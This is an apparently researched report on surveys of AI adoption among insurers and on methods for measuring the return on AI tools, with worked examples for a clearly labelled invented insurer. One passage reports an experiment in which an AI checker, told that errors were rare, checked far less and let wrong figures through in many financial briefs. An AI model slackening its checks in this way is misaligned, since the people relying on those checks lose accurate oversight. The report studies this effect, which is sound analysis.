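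A sponsor can influence a survey's result without inventing figures by inviting its own customers, grouping "most" and "some" workflows into one answer, or choosing which number goes in the headline. Earnix's 81% and 23% come from the same 400 executives, but a release that opened with 23% would have given a very different impression of the industry.

EIOPA's survey is a useful check because a regulator has no AI product to sell. Its 65% figure suggests that vendors aren't simply inventing high counts. But insurers may be careful about what they tell their regulator. EIOPA also found that most applications had not got beyond a proof of concept, which is closer to Capgemini's findings than to Earnix's.

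### Who answers the questions

BlackRock's survey is the clearest evidence that reported AI use depends on the respondent's rank. Among top executives, 73% reported at least one scaled use of AI, compared with 51% of everyone else. Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) reported this 22-point gap in late October.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between top executives and managers. If only 60 of the 463 respondents were top executives, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points, and a more even split would make it smaller. Differences between the two groups' companies could explain some of the gap. But if each executive had a colleague among the managers surveyed, at least 22% of the companies would have an executive who reported scaled use of AI and a manager who did not.

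It is unclear whether the executives or the managers are closer to the truth. The executives may be more accurate, because one system is enough for a yes and a manager may not know about a system in another department. But "scaled" is a matter of judgement, and executives often hear about a project from the people whose budgets depend on it. A manager whose team tried the tool and went back to spreadsheets might describe it differently. All the respondents were investment professionals, so many probably know the claims department only at second hand.

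Whichever rank is right, the mix of ranks can change the total considerably. If top executives made up 20% of BlackRock's sample, about 55% of respondents would report a scaled use, and if they made up 80%, about 69% would. Moody's two-thirds lies within that range. In the Datos Insights survey, 61% of the 42 respondents were chief information officers, chief technology officers or senior vice-presidents of IT. They know which systems are live, but being responsible for those systems could bias their answers.

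Capgemini surveyed employees separately. Of 209 underwriters in 16 markets, 31% used an underwriting system with AI recommendations, and of 200 claims adjusters, 34% used document and image analysis tools every day. An insurer can have such a tool in production while most of its underwriters work without it, so staff surveys are probably better for estimating how much of the work involves AI, and executives' answers are probably better for estimating how many companies have any.

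As in KPMG's survey, many executives in EXL's study seem to have overrated their companies, since 76% of insurers believed they were ahead of their competitors.

### How much could be chance?

Even a perfectly designed survey would miss the true share by some amount, because it reaches only some of the companies. If the companies are a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

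where p is the share that answered yes and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors.

For a result of two-thirds, p(1 − p) is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. With 21 respondents, as in Moody's Asia-Pacific survey, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.222 / 21), or about 20 percentage points either way. With 59 respondents it is 12 points, and with 152 it is 7.5. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents, and a margin of three points would take about 950. The margin is smaller if the sample covers much of a small market. If the 21 insurers came from a market of 40, it would be about 14 points.

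Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between Moody's two-thirds and Verisk's 70%, since Verisk's margin of error with 130 respondents would be about eight points. The gap between Moody's and Capgemini is too large for chance to explain easily. If 60% of Capgemini's insurers were at an early stage, at most 40% were beyond it, which is 27 points below Moody's figure. Even if Moody's had asked only 21 companies, the combined margin of error of the two surveys would be only about 21 points.

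However, none of these samples appears to be random. A random sample would give every insurer in a market the same chance of selection and get an answer from everyone selected. In practice, organisations ask the companies they can reach. The Big "I" emailed its own members, according to its *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* (2026). Others typically rely on clients, conference audiences or companies they rate.

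Who replies can also bias a survey. Suppose half of all insurers use AI, and 20% of users answer a survey about it but only 10% of non-users do. If the survey went to 1,000 insurers, 100 users and 50 non-users would reply, so two-thirds of respondents would be users. Inviting 10,000 insurers would shrink the margin of error but still give two-thirds, because users would still be twice as likely to reply.

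Some of the 344 executives in Capgemini's sample probably work at the same company or at companies in the same group. The report thanks just under 60 organisations by name, including several companies each from AXA, Zurich and Tokio Marine, though the list may be incomplete. Colleagues at one insurer will tend to give similar answers, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

### How far is AI mainstream?

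AI is mainstream among North American insurers if the word means that most have at least one AI system in production. Moody's and Datos Insights both found that a majority do, and Raymond concluded from Celent's survey that most insurers now have generative or agentic AI in production. The samples may all be biased in the same direction, since companies with something to report were probably more likely to respond. But the bias would have to be severe to make a minority look like two-thirds, and the predictive models that many insurers had years ago would also count as AI systems.

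Moody's two-thirds are most likely companies that have live AI in one or more core functions, often for a limited number of tasks or staff. The evidence does not support the stronger reading that AI does a large part of the work at most insurers. Almost none of the insurers in Krantz's survey had widespread adoption, only 17% of those in the Datos Insights eBook were running AI agents, and fewer than a quarter of those in Earnix's survey used AI to process claims.

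It is becoming common for people at independent agencies to use AI on their own, but it is not yet a standard part of how the agencies run. To calculate its return, an agency owner would first have to find out which employees use it and for what.

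## How could an insurer measure the return on an AI system?

To measure the return on an AI system, an insurer has to estimate what its costs and results would have been without the system. That means defining what the system is for, recording how the work went beforehand, adding up the costs, and comparing staff who use the system with similar staff who don't. The insurer can then convert the difference into money, and repeat the measurement when the system or the work changes.

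The main example below is an invented insurer with $1 billion of premium and $650 million of claims costs a year. Its 400 claims handlers spend an average of 150 minutes on each of the year's 200,000 claims. The insurer buys a generative AI tool that summarises the documents in a claim file.

### What to measure, and the record beforehand

An insurer can measure the return on a specific use of AI, such as a summary that handlers read before they value a claim, but "AI in claims" is too vague to measure. Snape writes in *Insurance's gen AI reckoning has come* that many insurers and brokers now judge AI one use at a time, asking, for example, whether a particular system has cut handling time or errors. In a June 2026 column for PropertyCasualty360, Kirstin Marr suggested five measures for a tool that sorts applications for underwriters: turnaround time, the share of quotes that become policies,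 losses, broker satisfaction and underwriters' capacity.

The insurer should choose its main measure before the launch. If it tests five unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant change even if the tool has no effect.

The measure should also be closely tied to financial results. The Nordic insurer If P&C Insurance used a language model to find certain items in claims that need special treatment (it keeps their nature confidential). *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with claims handlers who went on working as before on the same 3,743 claims. Over five months the model flagged 1,034 items and the handlers 68. But the company had too few investigators to follow up most of them and opened only 26 investigations. The handlers had found 21 of those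 26 items themselves, so the model added at most five investigations despite flagging about 15 times as many items.

The project's baseline is also puzzling. The company's analysis had found that handlers identify 70% of the items. If that were true of these claims, the 68 items the handlers found would mean there were about 97 in total, and most of the model's flags would be false. But the company's experts thought the model's total was about right, which would mean the handlers had found only about 7%. The 70% may come from a different set of claims. Until the company knows which figure is right for its handlers, it can't tell how much better the model is.

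*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which the British government updated in July 2025, recommends documenting exactly how the work is done before introducing an AI system. The hypothetical insurer might spend six months recording handling times, payments, reopened claims and complaints. It should take the times from its claims system rather than a staff questionnaire, because staff may misjudge them. When the research group METR timed experienced programmers with and without AI, the programmers misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*).

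### What the system costs

The supplier's invoice is only part of the cost. The invented insurer's tool costs $1.67 million a year, or $8.35 a claim.

| Cost | How the insurer calculates it | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1.5 million to connect the tool to the claims system, spread over three years | $0.50 million |
| Running | Licences and computing | $0.45 million |
| Checking | Senior handlers recheck 5% of claims, at 30 minutes each and $60 an hour | $0.30 million |
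| Training | 10 hours for each of 400 handlers, at $60 an hour | $0.24 million |
| Maintenance | Staff who monitor and update the tool | $0.18 million |

The fee for the AI model is often tiny. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) estimates that an experimental underwriting system costs $0.29 to $0.55 a case in model fees and saves $60 to $75 of labour. Dividing the saving by the fee gives a return of more than 100 to 1, which is too high because the estimate leaves out delays, exceptions, rework and the cost of building the system. Roya and Lemieux, in *AI adoption in P&C insurance*, call model and cloud fees "usually a rounding error" next to the effects on claims and pricing, and say that the time people spend reviewing the output is often the main running cost. Both are consultants at PwC, which sells advice on such projects. The invented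 insurer spends more on licences and computing than on checking, but even if it halved its spending on licences and computing, the tool would still cost more than $1.4 million a year.

### Who gets the tool first

Comparing handling times before and after the launch, the simplest way to estimate the benefit, can give a badly wrong answer. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, chosen at random. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their average chat fell 5%, from 534 seconds to 508. Compared with the agents who did not have the assistant, however, their chats became only 1.1% shorter. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but most of the 5% would probably have happened without the assistant. All the agents had less than a year's experience, so many were presumably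 getting faster with practice.

Random selection works because the two groups then differ only by chance in experience, workload and enthusiasm for AI. If handlers volunteered instead, the most enthusiastic would use the tool, and the insurer could mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for the effect of the tool. The invented insurer could draw lots to give the tool to 200 of its 400 handlers. It could also randomise by claim, so each handler sees a summary for some claims and not for others. That would make the groups of claims more alike, but according to the British government's guidance, switching between two ways of working can confuse staff and change the result.

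A manager may be unwilling to withhold a useful tool from half the department. In a staged rollout, also called a stepped-wedge design, everyone gets the tool eventually and only the order is random. Suppose the insurer divides its handlers into eight teams and draws lots for which two start each quarter. Two teams have the tool in the first quarter, four in the second, six in the third and all eight in the fourth. In each of the first three quarters, the insurer can compare the teams that have the tool with those that don't.

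The usual calculation is the difference in differences. If the first teams' average falls from 150 minutes to 129 while the waiting teams' average falls from 150 to 144, perhaps because of a new claim form, the tool's effect is (129 − 150) − (144 − 150), or −15 minutes. In a before-and-after comparison of the first teams alone, the effect would have appeared to be −21 minutes. The method assumes that without the tool both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the order was drawn by lot than if managers chose it.

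If an insurer starts with the team that has the worst backlog, as managers might prefer, the tool would get the credit for any recovery, even though an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a better one whatever the insurer does. This effect is called regression to the mean.

The comparison should include everyone with access to the tool, even those who ignore it. Alibaba's agents used the assistant's suggestions in only 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and Wang's group estimate that going from never using the tool to always using it would shorten chats by 4.1% among agents who took it up. That estimate can help an insurer decide whether to encourage more use, but an insurer that pays for 400 licences should base its ROI on the average effect across all 400 handlers.

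The insurer also has to choose how to average the change in time across claims. Lijo reanalysed METR's records of 246 programming tasks and found that AI added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to total hours. Measuring the percentage change for a typical claim gives a five-minute windscreen claim the same weight as a ten-hour injury claim. The insurer should compare total hours because those are what it pays for.

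### When everyone already has the tool

If every handler has the tool, the insurer has no comparison group and must estimate what would have happened without the tool. Actuaries faced the same problem when evaluating disease management programmes, through which health insurers help people with chronic illnesses stay well. In *An Actuarial Method for Evaluating Disease Management Outcomes*, a paper for the Society of Actuaries, Duncan (2005) projects results from before the programme forward, using the trend among people outside it, and subtracts the actual results.

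In Duncan's example, 50,000 chronically ill members have 600 hospital admissions per 1,000 people in the year before the programme. Admissions among other members grow by 5.3%, so the expected rate for the next year is 600 × 1.053, or 631.8. The actual rate is 576, which is 55.8 per 1,000 lower than expected. That comes to 2,790 avoided admissions, a saving of $22.3 million at $8,000 each. Comparing the two years directly would give only 1,200 avoided admissions and a saving of $9.6 million.

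A claims department could do the same with handling times if it had a suitable trend, perhaps from a type of claim for which nobody uses the tool. But the result can depend heavily on the rules for which cases to count. Duncan, Owen and Dove (2006), in *Testing Actuarial Methods for Evaluating Disease Management Savings Outcomes*, applied the method to a disease management programme for older members of Highmark, a health insurer in Pennsylvania. Their main version found a first-year saving of $41.54 a month for each chronically ill member. When they changed the rules for who counted as chronically ill, and from when, the same records gave results from a loss of $0.47 to a saving of $58.36, or in total from a loss of $0.3 million to a saving of $35.3 million. An insurer that chose its rules after seeing such results could largely choose the return it reported, so there is good reason to write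 the rules down first.

### From minutes to money

Suppose a trial shows that the invented insurer's tool saves 15 minutes a claim. Across 200,000 claims a year, that is 50,000 hours, worth $3 million at $60 an hour. With a cost of $1.67 million, the ROI is (3.00 − 1.67) / 1.67, or 80%.

This assumes that every saved minute is worth its full cost in wages. Dan Saulter, who runs the claims firm Davies, told Snape about a similar approach, adding up the five-, ten- and twenty-minute savings for each handler to gauge productivity. This is a reasonable way to estimate capacity, but the insurer still pays the handlers' salaries, so it has no more cash unless it uses the saved time. Roya and Lemieux don't count saved time as ROI unless it leads to a result such as less overtime, lower payments to outside firms or more claims handled by the same staff.

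The 50,000 hours equal the claims work of 40 handlers. If 16 handlers leave and the insurer doesn't replace them, it turns 40% of the time into cash and saves $1.2 million. The rest of the time might go into longer calls with customers or lighter workloads. These may have some value, but the insurer can't use them to pay the supplier, and on a cash basis the ROI is minus 28%. To break even, the insurer would have to turn about 56% of the time into cash.

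The tool might also reduce claims costs, for instance if a summary reveals that a garage has sent the same invoice twice. A 0.2% fall in claims costs would save $1.3 million, more than the cash from all the saved time. The ROI would then be 50%.

| | All saved time counts | 40% of time becomes cash | 40% becomes cash and claims costs fall by 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time | $3.00 million | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |
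| Lower claims costs | None | None | $1.30 million |
| Cost of the tool | $1.67 million | $1.67 million | $1.67 million |
| Net benefit | $1.33 million | −$0.47 million | $0.83 million |
| ROI | 80% | −28% | 50% |

The tool and the 15 minutes saved are the same in all three columns. A company that reports an 80% return and one that reports a 28% loss may therefore differ only in how they value a saved hour.

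Even in the third case, the combined ratio would improve by only $0.83 million / $1 billion, or 0.08 points, for example from 97 to 96.92. One hailstorm that cost the insurer $10 million would raise the ratio by a point, so nobody could find the tool's effect in the annual accounts.

### Why some gains are easier to detect

A trial is much more sensitive than the accounts, but it also has limits. Handling times and claim costs vary from claim to claim, so two groups of claims will differ somewhat even if the tool does nothing. For two groups of equal size, the number of claims needed in each is approximately

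n = 15.7 × (CV/d)².

Here d is the relative effect the insurer wants to detect, such as 0.10 for a 10% cut. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a CV of 1 means the typical spread is as large as the average. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the tool has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. The 2 accounts for random variation in both groups.

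The tool saves 15 minutes, or 10% of the average handling time. If handling time has a CV of 1, the insurer needs 15.7 × (1/0.10)², or about 1,570 claims in each group, to detect that saving. Claim costs vary more, because most claims are small and a few are very large. With a CV of 3, detecting the 0.2% fall would take 15.7 × (3/0.002)², or about 35 million claims in each group. The table shows how long the invented insurer would need if half of its 200,000 claims a year went into each group.

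| Effect to detect | CV | Claims per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% cut in handling time | 1 | 1,570 | 6 days |
| 2% cut in handling time | 1 | 39,250 | 5 months |
| 5% cut in claim cost | 3 | 56,520 | 7 months |
| 1% cut in claim cost | 3 | 1.4 million | 14 years |
| 0.2% cut in claim cost | 3 | 35 million | 353 years |

In a year-long trial, this insurer could reliably detect a fall in claim costs only if it were about 3.8% or more. A fall of that size would be worth more than $24 million a year, over 14 times what the tool costs. The insurer can prove the time saving within weeks, but it can't observe the fall in claim costs that a positive cash return depends on.

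The insurer would need more claims than the formula gives, because the formula treats every claim as independent. Claims dealt with by the same handler tend to resemble one another, since some handlers are consistently quicker or more thorough than others. If each handler contributes 50 claims to the trial and 5% of the variation in handling time is between handlers, the insurer needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5, times as many claims. That raises the requirement from 1,570 claims per group to about 5,400, from 108 handlers. In Lijo's simulations of 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, analyses that ignored this similarity produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect only 88% of the time.

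The same calculation applies to brokers, but they have fewer clients. Anurag Shah of SIAA, an alliance of independent insurance agencies, told Snape that if a firm improves renewals by even a small percentage, "you can show the math very clearly". The revenue from a higher renewal rate is easy to calculate, but it is harder to show that AI raised the rate. A broker would need about 55,000 clients in each group to detect a rise from 90% to 90.5%, far more than most brokers have.

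### Calculating gains too small to observe

An insurer can sometimes count a small saving directly. If the tool is meant to catch duplicate invoices, the insurer can list the ones it caught, remove those that handlers would have spotted anyway, and add up the rest. A total of $1.3 million would be decent evidence for the 0.2% saving, even though the saving isn't visible in the average claim cost. But the list would omit the tool's failures, such as claims the insurer overpaid because a summary left something out.

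Actuaries have tried to calculate a pricing model's value from its accuracy. A talk at a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar (2008) described the "value of lift", the loss that a better model helps an insurer avoid. Suppose an insurer charges every driver $1,000 a year, and half of them cost $500 in claims and the other half $900. Claims average $700, or 70% of premium. If a competitor with a better model identifies the $500 drivers and wins them with lower prices, the first insurer keeps only the $900 drivers, and its claims rise to 90% of premium. Avoiding that increase is worth $200 for each remaining driver.

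Hedges (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance*, goes further and derives a formula for the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premium:

LR = (1/M) × [(1 + ρ²/CV²) / (ρ²(1 + 1/CV²))]^(η − ½).

M is the price divided by the predicted claims cost. ρ is the correlation between customers' predicted and true expected costs, and CV is now the spread of true expected costs among customers. The elasticity η is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A less accurate model raises the loss ratio because customers tend to buy when the insurer has underestimated their risk and go elsewhere when it has overestimated it.

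With a CV of 2 and an elasticity of 1.2, values that Hedges uses in tests, raising ρ from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the loss ratio by about 1.7%. For the invented insurer, that would be 1.1 points, or $11 million a year. An insurer would need to test that figure before putting it in a budget. It can only estimate ρ, because it sees its customers' actual claims but not their true expected costs. The formula also leaves out competitors' reactions. Hedges, who works at the American insurer Lemonade, checked the formula on simulated customers, which confirms the mathematics under the stated assumptions but doesn't show that real customers behave that way.

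### Slow claims, changing claims and overlapping tools

Some claims take years to settle. An insurer usually knows the cost of a dented door within weeks, but an injured driver may need several operations and then go to court. Until a claim settles, the insurer relies on a reserve, its estimate of what it still has to pay.

A useful AI tool can look expensive if it speeds up settlement without changing what claims finally cost. Suppose that after six months the insurer has paid 60% of the final cost of claims handled with the tool and 50% of the final cost of the rest. Payments in the tool's group are then 20% higher. Actuaries normally project final costs from how earlier claims grew, but those claims were handled at the old speed, so the projection would exaggerate the final cost of the faster group. The insurer can wait for claims to settle, or estimate a separate growth pattern for each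 group once it has enough data. In the meantime, it can follow what Roya and Lemieux call leading indicators, such as handling speed and how often staff override the tool, but these do not establish what the claims will cost.

The mix of claims can change as well. Suppose simple claims take 60 minutes, complex ones take 240, and the insurer has equal numbers of each, so the average is 150 minutes. If simple claims rise to 60% of the total, the average falls 12% to 132 minutes, although nobody works any faster. A random comparison group solves this problem because its mix changes too. Without one, the insurer has to compare claims of the same type, and the result depends on how well it has defined the types.

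Insurers also tend to make several changes at once. Snape cites Deloitte's finding that the gains from AI are often hard to separate from those of other projects, such as cleaning up data and redesigning processes. Suppose the summarising tool saves 15 minutes on its own and a triage model saves 10, but the two together save 18 because both spare handlers some of the same reading. If each supplier reports its own trial, the insurer will think it has saved 25 minutes. If the insurer instead works out what it would lose by cancelling each tool while keeping the other, it will count 8 minutes for the summaries and 3 for the triage model, only 11 in total.

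To find the joint effect, the insurer can randomly assign its handlers to four groups that use neither tool, only the first, only the second, or both. Five tools would require 32 groups, so it would be more practical to calculate one ROI for the whole package, including the cost of the data clean-up if the benefits depend on it.

### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

A tool can save time by making the work worse. Handlers who trust a summary may stop opening the original file, which would reduce the time recorded for each claim. Lijo tested a similar effect with an AI model that checked financial briefs written by another model. When Lijo told the checker that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. The experiment did not test people, but a claims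 department should find out whether its handlers also check too little when they trust the tool.

Lijo suggests calculating how much an additional error can cost before it cancels out the time saved. The invented insurer's tool saves $15 of time per claim and costs $8.35, a gain of $6.65. If it causes one more error in every 100 claims, the insurer loses money once the average additional error costs more than $665, even if all the saved time is worth money. Wrongly paying one average claim of $3,250 in full would cancel the gain from almost 500 others.

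If the tool caused overpayments that raised claims costs by 0.2%, the ROI would fall from 80% to about 2%. A comparison of average claim costs could not detect a change this small in either direction.

Wrong refusals are worse for measurement because they look like savings. Refusing only 400 valid claims of average size, out of 200,000, would reduce the insurer's claims costs by $1.3 million. The 50% return in the third case could come from a tool that catches duplicate invoices or from one that refuses 400 valid claims, and the insurer could not tell which from its claims costs alone.

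Insurers can find some wrong refusals by looking at appeals. The British government's guidance includes an invented example in which officials reject 10% of grant applications when they use a fraud-flagging system and 5% when they don't, but the same share of rejections is overturned on appeal. The guidance treats this as a sign that the system has not led to more wrongful rejections. But if 4% of rejections are wrong in both groups, doubling the rejections also doubles the number of applicants wrongly rejected. An insurer should therefore count successful appeals per 1,000 claims received, not per refusal, though this will still miss customers who never appeal.

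A better method is to have experienced handlers re-examine a random sample of claims from both groups without knowing which ones involved the tool. Errors are easier to compare than claim costs because an error counts once whether it is worth $200 or $200,000. To detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5%, the insurer would have to audit about 6,700 claims in each group. At 30 minutes per claim, the audit would cost about $400,000, or a quarter of the tool's annual cost.

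An insurer could also count how often customers come back with the same problem, which measures of speed and average satisfaction would miss. Ni and colleagues counted repeat contacts within three days at Alibaba. The AI assistant improved customers' ratings of the service but had no significant effect on repeat contacts overall, and repeat contacts rose for the agents who had the highest ratings before the trial.

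### Measuring again

A result from one year may not hold in the next, because the supplier may replace the underlying model, handlers may grow careless or more skilled, or the claims may change. The British government therefore recommends repeating evaluations and recording which AI model was used.

This is hard to reconcile with how long a good evaluation takes. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*, which draws on 13 evaluations of AI in health care, recommends allowing at least two years when a technology is introduced at several sites. Planning, establishing the baseline and letting staff get used to the technology each took several months. Only two of the 13 were designed as randomised trials. An insurer that spent two years on its first trial might finish with a precise estimate for a version of the tool it no longer uses.

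A cheaper option is to switch the tool off for a random 5% of claims. For the invented insurer, that is 10,000 claims a year, at a cost of about $150,000 in time not saved. Comparing these claims with the other 190,000 each year would be enough to detect a change of about 3% in handling time, and auditors could draw samples from both groups. But if staff forget how to work without the tool, the 5% will gradually take longer to handle than they did under the old process, and the tool will seem to improve every year.

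## Why do most insurers not track returns, and why do they keep spending?

Few insurers can measure returns this carefully. AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurance, surveyed 152 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf) in November 2025. As mentioned earlier, only 13% felt very confident of measuring AI's ROI accurately. AM Best published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence Appears to Be Ready, But Most Insurers Are Not*.

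Of these companies, 41% were actively using AI across core business areas, and nearly 20% considered themselves at an advanced stage. The 41% is well below Moody's two-thirds, but AM Best surveyed them almost a year before Moody's published its findings. Live use was most common in IT and software development, at 38%, followed by administration and operations, at 27%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026). These departments don't set prices or pay claims, so the financial effect of their AI is hard to see.

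Respondents most often named data readiness as an obstacle to using AI (45%), followed by security and privacy (43%), connecting AI to old computer systems (41%), a shortage of skilled staff (38%) and an unclear business case or ROI (34%). Poor data and old systems also make returns harder to measure. An insurer that keeps its claims records in three systems with different formats may struggle to work out how long an average claim took last year.

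Many companies that are not very confident they can measure ROI do not seem to consider this an obstacle. In the survey, 87% were not very confident, but only 34% named an unclear business case or ROI as an obstacle, so at least 53% lacked confidence without naming that obstacle. Over the next 12 to 24 months, 66% planned to raise their AI spending, so at least 53% planned to spend more without being very confident that they could measure the return.

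Most reported gains in workforce productivity and satisfaction (63% small, 11% significant), but 78% saw no effect on premium growth. Jason Hopper of AM Best said ROI would be difficult to measure yet because the technology is relatively new and the cost benefits "will likely take years to materialize". That is a good reason not to have a final figure yet, but it doesn't explain why an insurer would fail to record a baseline, which is easiest to do at the start.

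### Why nobody has the figure

Many insurers do not decide what to measure. In Capgemini's survey of property and casualty insurers, 42% set no key performance indicators (KPIs) for AI. An insurer that has not chosen handling time as a measure has little reason to record it for six months before a launch. In October, Insurance Business' *Saving time is not our ROI* (2026) described measurement as a discipline that most organisations had not yet built. Neither source gives the share of insurers that record a baseline, but that share is probably no higher than the share that set KPIs.

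Capgemini also asked insurers how much AI had improved particular results. Of those insurers, 37% had not measured its effect on costs, 50% had not measured its effect on revenue growth, and 56% had not measured its effect on the time needed to bring a product to market. Since 42% had set no KPIs for AI, at least 5% gave a figure for cost savings without having any KPIs. Some of those figures are probably estimates made afterward.

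The cost may also be spread across departments. *How Insurers Can Find the Most Value From Their AI Investments* (Howard, 2026) reports Accenture's finding that insurers split ownership of AI and investment in it when they concentrate on separate areas of the business. Only 23% of insurers had integrated AI across the whole company. In the invented insurer from the previous section, the IT department might pay to build and maintain the summarising tool, and the training department might pay for the courses. Of the $1.67 million annual cost, the claims department would then see only the $0.75 million for licences, computing and checking. If it valued the saved time at $3 million, it would calculate an ROI of 300% instead of 80%.

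Prices that vary with use make the cost harder to predict. Suppose the invented insurer's bill includes $0.30 million for the pages the tool reads, at $0.03 a page and 50 pages a claim. The insurer then replaces the tool with an agent that reads each page four times to check its own work. The charge rises to $1.2 million and the total cost to $2.57 million. The ROI falls from 80% to 17%, even though claims handlers still save 15 minutes a claim. An insurer that calculated its return only once, before the change, would now be using the wrong figure. Variable pricing is probably a lesser reason for now, since model fees are usually small and it does not appear among the obstacles reported from AM Best's survey.

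Other costs tend to rise after a pilot. Chris Raimondo of EY, an accounting and consulting firm, says the cost of securing and overseeing AI is making insurers more selective about which projects they expand (Snape, 2026, *For insurers, the AI bill gets bigger after the pilot*). A business case based on the pilot's costs would miss much of this increase.

Insurers often buy AI as part of other software, where it may have no separate price. In AM Best's survey, 68% of respondents named third-party products as one source of their AI, Insurance Journal reported. That figure includes AI that insurers buy separately, so the share with bundled AI could be much lower. Suppose a supplier adds document summaries to a claims system and raises the yearly fee from $2.0 million to $2.2 million. If the summaries are worth $0.3 million a year and the whole increase pays for them, the ROI is 50%. If half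 the increase would have happened anyway, the ROI is 200%. The supplier may also switch the feature on for every customer at once, which leaves the insurer with no comparison group and perhaps no baseline.

Often no one is responsible for an AI project's results. Capgemini found that 55% of insurers saw unclear ownership of AI projects as a barrier, and the same share cited the lack of a clear ROI. The two problems probably reinforce each other. An IT department can report how many people log in to a tool, and a claims department can report how fast it closes files, but neither has to compare the benefit with the full cost. Outside Capgemini's top-performing tenth, only 30% of insurers organised teams from different departments around shared KPIs. Eric Merville, claims director at the insurer Generali, told Capgemini that AI projects go wrong when IT leads them without enough knowledge of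 the business. He also said that productivity measures often ignore real constraints and what the same money or time could have achieved elsewhere.

Managers may also prefer not to know a tool's returns. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the summarising tool loses $0.47 million a year in cash, as in one of the earlier cases, and that finding out would cost $100,000. An insurer willing to cancel a losing tool should measure, because it would save an average of $188,000 in the first year by doing so. But the head of claims who chose the tool could lose the budget and some credibility if the result is bad. A good result is also risky, because a manager who proves that the tool saves 50,000 hours may have to explain why the department still needs 40 of its claims handlers.

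The evidence for this last reason is indirect. Only 27% of the insurers in Capgemini's survey spent money for organisational change on redesigning incentives and workflows, while 86% spent it on basic training. Many managers therefore probably still work to targets set before the AI was introduced. This gives them little reason to volunteer to measure the AI's return, but it doesn't show that they avoid measuring it.

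### Why other businesses say they measure

A survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, published in February 2026, seems to show that companies in general are much more likely than insurers to track AI's returns. It covered more than 1,200 businesses of all kinds around the world, and 63% said they were actively measuring the ROI of AI, Insurance Journal reported. They expected AI's benefits to take 28 months, on average, to outweigh the upfront costs.

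The 50-point gap between Gallagher's 63% and AM Best's 13% is far too large for chance to explain. The margin of error would be about five points for AM Best's figure, which is based on 152 respondents, and under three for Gallagher's. But the two surveys asked about different things. A company can measure its ROI every quarter and still doubt that the result is accurate, because it is hard to separate the effect of one AI tool from everything else that changed in the same year.

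Other surveys of insurers give results between these two, and the share tends to fall as the question gets stricter.

| Source | Who | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Businesses of all kinds | Actively measure ROI | 63% |
| Capgemini | Property-casualty insurers | Gave a figure for AI's effect on costs | 63% |
| Capgemini | Property-casualty insurers | Set KPIs for AI | 58% |
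| Datos Insights | Insurers | Can measure ROI | Under 25% |
| AM Best | Insurers and managing general agents | Very confident of measuring ROI accurately | 13% |
| Evident | 30 large insurers | Publish a total return from AI | 10% |

On the looser questions, insurers look much like everyone else. If AM Best had asked its 152 companies whether they measured ROI at all, perhaps half or more would have said yes. If Gallagher had asked its respondents whether they were very confident in the accuracy of their figures, its 63% would probably have been much lower. Moody's finding that most companies don't track returns consistently is compatible with Gallagher's, because Moody's asked a stricter question.

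Gallagher's figure of 63% for businesses that say they measure their ROI may also be too high. The same share had put AI into operation in at least part of the company. Unless every one of those businesses measures its ROI, which would be surprising, some of the businesses that say they measure it have not yet put AI into operation. A company still running trials might say it measures ROI when it has little more than a forecast in a spreadsheet.

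Insurers may still differ from other companies in how AI affects their revenue. In Gallagher's survey, 82% of businesses said AI was already having a positive effect on revenue, whereas 78% of AM Best's respondents saw no effect on premium growth. A retailer can use AI to recommend another product and count the extra sales the same day. Insurers mostly wanted AI for goals that don't bring in premium directly, such as better employee productivity (68% of AM Best's respondents) and lower operating costs (47%).

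Gallagher found that technology and financial services companies were the most likely to have a framework for measuring ROI, so the difference isn't simply that finance is harder to measure than retail. Among large financial companies, though, banks seem to be ahead of insurers. Evident found that almost 30% of the 50 banks it follows disclose a total return from AI, compared with three of its 30 insurers. The other insurers still judge AI by process measures rather than financial results, according to Insurance Business' *Allianz leads the pack*. A company can measure a return without publishing it, so the comparison is better evidence of willingness to disclose than of ability to measure.

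The 28 months is a forecast by companies that measure ROI, and it is longer than many financial companies are willing to wait. Capgemini cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 47% of AI decision-makers in financial services said their organisations required a positive return within a year.

Such a deadline gives managers another reason not to measure returns. A system that costs $2.8 million at the start and then brings in $100,000 a month pays for itself in 28 months. After a year it has brought in $1.2 million, so its ROI is minus 57%. A manager who expects the system to pay off eventually might decide it is safer to report hours saved instead.

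### How much insurers spend

Property and casualty insurers spent 0.6% of revenue on AI in 2025 and expected to spend 1.9% in 2026, according to a survey in BCG's *AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2026). BCG is a consultancy that advises insurers on AI.

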